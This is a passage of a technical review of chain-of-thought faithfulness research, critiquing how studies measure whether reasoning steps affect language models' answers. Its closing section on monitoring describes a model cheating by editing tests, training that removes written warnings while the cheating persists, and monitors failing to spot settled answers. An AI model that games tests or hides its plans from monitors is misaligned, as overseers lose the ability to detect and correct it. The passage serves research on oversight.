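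Thinking Machines bases its scores on the correct answer, which may explain why they are near zero on problems the models got wrong. Rerunning those problems with the models' own answers would show how much this choice contributes to the low scores.

Zhao and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about which answer to use. Their score uses the model's own answer, but their revised paper defines the comparison method, DropStep, with the correct answer in the main text and with y* in an appendix. The choice makes no difference on problems the model solves. Scalena and colleagues also track the model's own answer so that correctness won't affect their results, but they select chains by confidence in the correct answer, so their findings mostly describe successful reasoning.

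Whether the answer is correct is a reasonable outcome to measure when studying which steps improve accuracy, as Bao and colleagues did for whole chains, but a poor one for explaining a model's mistakes.

### Answers that take several tokens

The answer "3" is a single token, but √65/8 takes several. The probability of a longer answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Thinking Machines uses this product and notes that Zhao and colleagues don't fully specify their calculation.

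The measured effect of a step depends on how the answer's token probabilities are combined. If an answer has five tokens and altering a step lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.8, the joint probability falls from 0.59 to 0.33, an effect of 0.26. A chapter in a book from the technical publisher Manning instead averages the tokens' log-probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Exponentiated, that average falls from 0.9 to 0.8, an effect of 0.10. But the result isn't the probability of any event, so the difference isn't an ATE in the usual sense.

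Using only the first token is simpler but can confuse answers that share it. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the first token of both 17 and 19 is "1". Scalena and colleagues found such collisions between an intermediate guess and the final answer about 9% of the time on average and discarded the affected chains.

Other methods measure confidence in whatever answer the model gives. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes two such measures from research on stopping reasoning chains early, one based on the highest probability at each token and one on the average uncertainty over the answer's tokens. Neither would be enough here, because confidence can stay the same when the answer changes. For example, the model might give 3 a probability of 90% after the original step and 1 a probability of 90% after the altered step. Scalena and colleagues use a measure of this kind, but they also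 check whether the forced answer matches the final one.

The joint probability can also be too strict, because it counts only one way of writing the answer. "3", "$3" and "three dollars" are the same answer to Maya's problem. An experimenter could sample many forced answers and group the equivalent ones, but this would bring back sampling noise. When the probability is near 0.5, estimating a difference with a standard error of 0.0025 would take about 80,000 samples of each version, so sampling can't realistically check a cutoff of 0.005.

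### The wording and place of the cue

Thinking Machines asks for a boxed answer after the reasoning has ended, while Zhao and colleagues place a cue inside the reasoning. Thinking Machines argues that this difference mainly shifts the baseline probability and not the TTS, because the score measures relative changes. But the TTS is a difference between probabilities, and the same change in log-odds produces a smaller difference when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. In the table, the altered step always lowers the log-odds by 2, and only the baseline changes.

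| Baseline set by the cue | Original step | Altered step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| Confident | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.041 |
| Nearly certain | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 0.002 |

A cue that makes the model more confident could therefore turn an influential step into a decorative one.

The cue may also explain why the effects of the trigonometric check were so small, about 6 × 10⁻¹² and 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Unless Zhao and colleagues used higher precision than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of "cot x" was probably close to zero, even though the chain had just stated it as the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so two probabilities close to 1 can't differ by so little. The model may have been about to write a dollar sign or other formatting before the formula. In that case, the score would be near zero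 because the cue didn't fit the expected form of the answer, and it wouldn't measure the check's effect on the answer.

A simple safeguard is to force an answer after the full chain with the same cue and confirm that y* has a high probability. Repeating a sample of the measurements with two or three other cues would show how much the scores depend on the wording.

### What researchers average over

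The effect of one step is a single number only after the experimenter has chosen an altered version of the step, a corrupted context and a cue. Averaging over random offsets gives the expected effect of editing that step. Averaging over steps describes a chain, and averaging over questions describes a model's behavior on those problems.

These averages can give very different results. Suppose one chain has 200 steps, of which 10 are influential, and another has 10 steps, of which 5 are influential. Pooling all the steps gives 15 out of 210, or about 7%. Averaging the two chains' shares, 5% and 50%, gives 27.5%. Long chains dominate the pooled figure because it counts every step equally, whereas the second average counts every chain equally.

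Pooling results by position can also mix different kinds of problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models carried through fewer errors at later positions overall. But among altered steps with only three or four steps left, they carried through 29.4% of errors at early positions, 23.1% at middle positions and 30.6% at late positions. A late step with three or four steps left must come from a fairly short chain, and many of those came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks on which errors often spread. In that late group, models carried through 38.1% of errors on BIG-Bench Hard and only 4.8% on GSM8K. The apparent effect of position was largely an effect of the task, an example of Simpson's paradox.

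Steps from the same chain also aren't independent observations. They share a question, so if the model can answer it without reasoning, all of them may score near zero. Each step is also part of the context for later steps. Treating steps as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

Thinking Machines' results for Qwen3.5-4B cover 50 problems with an average of 31.7 steps each, or about 1,585 steps. If the steps were independent, the decorative share of 59.3% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If steps in the same chain had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the usual correction would multiply the variance by 1 + (31.7 − 1) × 0.2, or about 7, and raise the standard error to 3.3 points. The share for Qwen3.6-27B was 4.2 points lower. That difference is 2.3 times its standard error if the steps are independent, which would normally count as significant,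 but only 0.9 times after the correction.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues and Thinking Machines report these shares without confidence intervals. The simplest improvement is to resample whole questions. With 50 questions, a program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, keeps every step from each, and recalculates the result. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate 95% confidence interval. If two models attempt the same questions, the program should use the same draw for both and calculate the difference each time.

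Other studies of reasoning already do part of this. Garcia compares each question with itself and uses 2,000 resamples for differences in accuracy. Corrupting the last third of chains without an answer line lowered accuracy by 0.040, with 18 of the 300 questions going from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. These counts are more informative than the average alone. Bogdan and colleagues calculate several statistics within each chain before averaging them. Scalena and colleagues report a ratio of 4.6, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 4.9, based on 3,119 chains. Some of those chains answer the same question, so resampling chains independently would make the interval too narrow.

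The TTS can't be negative, so an interval for its mean will almost always lie above zero, even if the only differences come from harmless changes in wording. Researchers should calculate the same score for placebo edits and report an interval for the difference between the two means.

The interval also accounts only for what the experimenter varied. Thinking Machines generates one chain per problem by always choosing the most probable token, so resampling its problems doesn't measure how much scores would vary across other chains the model could write. A fuller report would include several chains for at least some questions, the spread of scores across offsets and cues, and the number of steps at which all four probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 for any effect to exceed the cutoff.

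## Whether a step with no measured effect was unused

Suppose an experimenter has chosen suitable edits and a suitable outcome, and a step still has almost no effect in either context. It is natural to say that the model didn't use the step, but this could mean three different things:

- The model's forced answer doesn't depend on the step.
- The step had no influence on what the model wrote next.
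- The model never carried out the calculation that the step describes.

A near-zero True-Thinking Score is evidence that the forced answer doesn't depend on the step, but only for the alterations and contexts the experimenter tried. A step may matter when only some of the earlier text is wrong, as in the triangle problem, and forcing the answer too early limits how large any effect can be. The score gives no evidence about the step's effect on what the model wrote next, because the experimenter removes that text. It also gives very little evidence about whether the model did the calculation.

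### Doing a calculation without needing it

To write "17" after "12 + 5 =", a model has to give that number a high probability, so it must already have added 12 and 5, or copied or remembered the total. The altered-step test measures what happens afterwards, when the model reads the finished line. If changing "17" doesn't change the final answer, the model didn't need to read "17", but the test doesn't show how the model came to write it.

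In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had to find which of five students had the greatest average speed. Its internal activity suggested that it already gave the correct answer, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97 at the first step. It then worked out the students' speeds over ten more steps, all arithmetically correct, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03. Altering one of those speeds would probably not have changed the answer. But a model is unlikely to write a series of correct speeds by luck, so it presumably did the divisions even though it didn't need them to reach its answer.

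A model may also do a calculation before writing it down. In Maya's chain, it may have added the two prices internally by the end of step 2, and it can use that sum later without reading step 3. The addition would then be essential to the answer even though the sentence describing it had no effect.

The evidence is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that low-scoring calculations can be redundant. Determining whether a calculation was also fake, meaning the model only appeared to do it, requires evidence from inside the model.

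### Removing the low-scoring steps together

Low-scoring steps could still matter jointly, as when two steps state the same total, but Zhao and colleagues' pruning experiment makes this less likely. They ranked all the steps in a chain by TTS, removed a fixed share from the bottom or the top, and gave the shortened chain back to the model. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% lowered accuracy slightly.

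If steps scored low mainly because other steps duplicated them, removing half the chain should have deleted many duplicates together and had a much larger effect than it did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that answers don't depend on most of these steps, even collectively.

The drop after removing high-scoring steps is less informative. Steps that state the final answer often score highly, and Garcia's answer-line experiments suggest that a model may simply copy the answer from them. Removing these steps removes both the text to copy and any reasoning they contain. Repeating the experiment on chains without stated answers would separate these two effects.

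Pruning also does not show whether the low-scoring steps helped the model write the other steps. In Maya's problem, the plan to add the notebook separately helped in this way. Deleting such a plan does no harm if the total it led to stays in the chain.

### Training on shorter chains

Zhao and colleagues also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on its own shortened chains. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 MATH solutions and trained the model on what remained for five passes through the data. They compared this with two other methods, TokenSkip and ST-ICL. TokenSkip trains on chains that another language model has shortened by dropping less important words. In ST-ICL, the model trains on concise solutions it wrote after seeing examples of them.

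| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| ST-ICL | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Lowest-scoring half removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The abstract and main text of the 2026 revision both report a 66% reduction in length. The table shows a fall from 732 to 488 tokens on MATH, a reduction of one third, so 66% is close to the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, the reduction was 20%.

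This saving is still useful, and accuracy did not fall. ST-ICL shortened the MATH chains by almost as much but lowered accuracy by nine points. The comparison would need a fairly large test set to be convincing. With 100 problems, a difference between 88% and 79% would be only 1.7 times its standard error.

The model wrote these chains from start to finish, unlike the pruned chains, so it evidently could reach the important steps with less text around them. But training changed the model, and it may have relied on the extra text before, just as a person who learns to do long division with fewer written lines may once have relied on those lines. The rise in GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 87% also suggests that training did more than remove unused steps. Training the same model on 300 full chains, and on 300 chains with half the steps removed at random, would show how much of the result depends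 on the scores.

### Steering a model towards or away from a step

The evidence about the model's internal state comes from steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the model's internal activity as it reads. Zhao and colleagues calculate the vector for a layer l of the network as

v = μ_TT − μ_DT.

Here μ_TT is the average activity at the last token of steps with a TTS of at least 0.9, and μ_DT is the same average for steps with a TTS of zero. If the two kinds of step differ consistently inside the model, v should point in the direction of that difference. They calculated v from AMC problems and then also used it on other problems.

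They ran two tests on altered steps. In both, the model could already give the correct answer from the context alone.

- In the engagement test, the model still answered correctly after reading the altered step. The experimenters added v to the step's tokens and recorded how often the answer became wrong, as it should if the model had started to follow the error.
- In the disengagement test, the altered step had led the model to a wrong answer. They subtracted v and recorded how often the correct answer returned.

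The table compares the results with those for random vectors of the same length. Each figure is the percentage of answers that changed at the layer where that vector worked best.

| Problems | Model | Engagement: random | Engagement: v | Disengagement: random | Disengagement: v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Qwen-2.5 | 4.0 | 55.0 | 26.9 | 55.7 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 3.5 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
| | Nemotron | 4.5 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
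| MATH | Qwen-2.5 | 2.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| | Nemotron | 21.5 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 56.3 |
| AIME | Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 | 55.5 | 21.4 | 53.6 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 47.1 |
| | Nemotron | 6.5 | 39.0 | 76.5 | 91.2 |

The engagement results are stronger than the disengagement results. A random vector rarely made a correct answer wrong, whereas v did so in about half of cases for Qwen-2.5. In the disengagement test, random vectors often restored the correct answer too. For Nemotron on AIME, v restored it in 91.2% of cases and a random vector in 76.5%. The model already had the answer before it read the altered step, so anything that garbled the step could bring the answer back.

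These results show that the scores track something inside the model that affects how strongly a step influences the answer. The vector also worked on CommonsenseQA, which has little in common with the competition problems used to derive the vector. It seems to act partly through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Adding the vector increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%.

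A model can draw on a step more strongly without reasoning through it. Many of the steps that score 0.9 or above may just state the answer, so the vector could represent something like "this line contains the result", and adding it could make the model copy a wrong number. The engagement test counts any wrong answer as a success. It would be more informative to check whether the new answer follows from the altered step, especially for steps that don't state a result directly.

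Both tests also exclude steps that let the model reach an answer it couldn't give before, so they don't show whether v works on the steps a model needs most.

In the earlier comparison with ATE(1) alone, the ATE(1) vector changed 41.6% of MATH answers. If that is its disengagement result, the table shows that the vector did no better than random vectors did for two of the three models. The full score evidently identifies more useful examples for steering than ATE(1) alone. This doesn't validate a low score in the same way, because the low-scoring group in the main experiments contains only steps that scored zero.

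To test how high a score must be to make a difference, Zhao and colleagues recalculated the vector for Nemotron using steps from several ranges of TTS instead of the highest-scoring ones. The vector's effect rose roughly with the scores and was negligible for steps below 0.03. They suggest that the model processes such steps much like those scoring zero, which would put the boundary for decorative steps well above 0.005. But the vector is also shorter when the two groups have similar internal activity, and a shorter vector would have less effect even if it pointed in the right direction. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would distinguish these explanations.

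Zhao and colleagues tested steering on self-verification steps in which every sentence scored below 0.005. They corrupted the context and kept cases where the model followed the earlier errors even though the check was correct. Adding the steering vector v to the check restored the correct answer in up to 51% of these cases, so the model could evidently use many of the checks but ordinarily didn't. "Decorative" therefore describes how the model treated a step on one occasion, and the same words could have affected the answer if the model's internal state had been different.

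### Answers that settle before the text does

Li and colleagues compared when an answer appears inside a model with when it appears in the text. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer with the logit lens, a method that turns a model's intermediate activity into probabilities for the next token. They treated a probability above 0.3 as a sign that the model had committed to that answer, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text so far.

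The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping categories.

| Category | Meaning | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The measures disagree and the internal probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The internal probability jumps but the text is no closer to stating the answer | 19.9% |
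| Contradictory state | The measures disagree and the internal signal is strong | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | The measures disagree for several steps, then agree again without any correction in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The model commits at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. But the definition also covers steps where the text already contains the answer while the internal probability stays low, which can happen when a chain lists all the options in a multiple-choice question. About 85% of confabulated steps come from chains that don't meet the criterion for premature convergence. Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps more closely and found that the model stayed committed to its answer throughout, but these are less than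 2% of the total. The share of text that models write after settling on an answer could therefore be well below 58%.

A model can also be reasoning while its internal probability of the answer stays steady. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-14B had to find a minimum value. It did the important work when it applied a standard inequality and wrote that the expression was at least 16, but the estimated probability of 16 as the answer was still 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 at the next step, when the model wrote, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16".

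### Swapping in text from another problem

To test whether confabulated steps matter, Li and colleagues replaced one with text of the same length from a different problem, left the rest of the chain in place, and asked the model for a short answer. They used 1,733 chains in which confabulation was the only kind of mismatch above their threshold. For comparison, they made the same swap at a nearby step and at a random step.

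| Step replaced | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | −0.002 | 0.78 |
| Step within two places of it | −0.020 | 0.013 |
| Random step outside the category | −0.021 | 0.007 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model actively ignored confabulated steps in its original run. The experiment doesn't show this, because the model had already written the rest of the chain using the original step as context. That later text could preserve anything useful from the step, and often the answer itself. This may also be why replacing a random step lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. The test supports the claim that the final answer doesn't depend on the step once the rest of the chain exists.

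The average also hides effects in opposite directions, as in the imaginary family of twenty. Replacing a step with irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 0.088 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with invented words, but raised it by 0.097 on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects. If the replacement improves the answer, the original step was influencing the model and making its answer worse.

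In a second experiment, the chain was cut at a confabulated step and the model had to answer from that point. Accuracy was 0.028 higher than after a cut at a nearby step and 0.078 higher than after a cut at a random one. The difference between confabulated and nearby steps varied greatly by task.

| Task | Chains | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning a route through a graph) | 39 | +0.103 |
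| Logical deduction | 400 | +0.080 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +0.077 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 400 | +0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.003 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 161 | −0.006 |
| PrOntoQA | 400 | −0.045 |

The differences for the last three tasks aren't statistically significant. The difference was 0.056 for models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. It was 0.008 for smaller models and 0.022 for 32-billion-parameter models, and neither was significant. Li and colleagues suggest that late steps are padding on tasks with simple answers, but that on tasks like MATH, models are still working towards the answer.

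That explanation is plausible, but their choice of cuts favours a positive result. They cut each chain at the confabulated step where the internal probability of the correct answer was highest, and a model is more likely to answer correctly there than at most other points. Choosing among confabulated steps at random would give a fairer comparison.

### How early models can answer

If models' answers were usually fixed before reasoning, the models should be able to give them near the start of a chain. Garcia tested this while models were writing their own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, by cutting the chain after each step and asking for the answer.

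| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

After the first step, the 3B model could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model only 4.1%. When Garcia gave the 3B model more and more of a correct solution, its accuracy also rose steadily, from 0.02 with no steps to 0.77 with four and 0.99 with the whole solution.

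Garcia concludes that the models compute the answer step by step as they write. The results show that these models need most of a chain to solve GSM8K problems, but not that every step contributes. A chain of eight steps could depend on only three and give a similar pattern. "Early" here also means immediately after the first step, so a model that settled on its answer halfway through wouldn't count as committing early.

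This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, whose clearest evidence of padding comes from tasks with simple answers. Their measure of early commitment is also easier to satisfy than Garcia's test. On a question with two possible answers, a completely undecided model could give each a probability of 0.5, which is above their threshold of 0.3. Garcia requires the model to produce the correct answer when stopped, which a model that has partly worked out the problem may fail to do.

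### Features that a chain shares with a direct answer

Conversely, a model can rely on something it doesn't write. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five models' internal activity when answering directly and when answering after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts.

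They identified the features that were active at the answer in both cases, removed them from the direct-answer run, and measured the change in the probability of the answer ŷ:

Δp = P(ŷ | original activity) − P(ŷ | activity without the shared features).

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. The amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of how large this drop was. Overall, questions with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than others to have an above-median causal effect.

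Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as evidence that the chain is faithful, because the same concepts support the answer with and without the chain. But both runs include the same question, and a model could derive the shared features from the question without using the chain. They also studied only cases where the model gave the same answer in both runs, so it could reach that answer without the chain. The experiment covers activity at the final answer and doesn't show which written steps mattered.

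It found that some features with a causal effect didn't correspond to anything in the written reasoning, and that some written content didn't appear among the most active features. In a question about Chinese folk art, for example, one shared feature responded to Chinese-to-English translation, which the model had no reason to mention. So a chain could omit part of what led to the answer even if every sentence in it had a high True-Thinking Score.

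### What low-effect steps mean for monitoring

Zhao and colleagues argue that decorative steps weaken the case for monitoring models by reading their reasoning, because a step that doesn't affect the answer may mislead readers about how the model reached that answer. This is a serious problem for some kinds of monitoring but not all.

Whether the model used a step matters most when a reader takes the step as evidence that the answer is reliable. A check can't correct an earlier mistake if the model follows the mistake anyway, so a chain with three checks can look safer than one with none without being safer.

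A reader looking for signs of bad intentions needs something different. Suppose a model writes "I could edit the test so that it passes" in 80% of chains where it goes on to cheat and 2% of chains where it doesn't, and that it cheats in 1% of all chains (invented figures). Among chains with that sentence, the share that end in cheating is

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.29.

When the sentence appears, the probability of cheating rises from 1% to 29%, so it is a useful warning even if deleting it wouldn't change what the model does. Monitoring depends on the text being associated with the behaviour, which the True-Thinking Score doesn't measure.

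But the association is less reliable when the text has no effect. If a model can cheat just as well without writing the sentence, training that penalises such sentences could remove the warning and leave the cheating. A model that needs to write down its plan in order to carry it out can't omit the plan from its reasoning so easily. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring under this condition in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

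The argument for monitoring difficult tasks depends on whether the task requires the chain as a whole, which is possible even if most of the sentences score near zero. Garcia's 3B model solved 1.5% of the GSM8K problems without a chain and 56% with one, and a monitor reading the chain would see every step, including the few the model needed. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore don't refute the argument, but they do mean that the important steps are harder to pick out, because the steps around them look much the same.

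Li and colleagues raise a more direct objection. Across 35 combinations of model and task, their measure of agreement between internal and written answers was lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. This would mean that where models most need chains, the chains are least informative about when the answer formed. But the result depends on ProsQA, without which the correlation is +0.09. It also concerns when an answer appears, while someone monitoring for harmful plans mainly needs to know whether the plan appears at all.

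A monitor may not be able to identify the important steps from the text. Li and colleagues had three language models sort 300 cases into their five categories. All three models agreed in 71% of cases, but the majority label matched the label from internal activity in only 24%. The models' labels were overwhelmingly premature convergence, whereas the labels from internal activity were mostly confabulated steps. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's answer can already be settled while its text still looks like normal deliberation.

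The disagreement is partly due to overlap between the categories. A model that settles on its answer early and keeps writing can fit both premature convergence and confabulated steps, so many of the judges' choices may have been reasonable. Each judge also gave each case one label, while the 58% figure for confabulated steps counts individual steps. It would be more informative to show judges two steps from the same chain and ask which has the larger measured effect on the answer.
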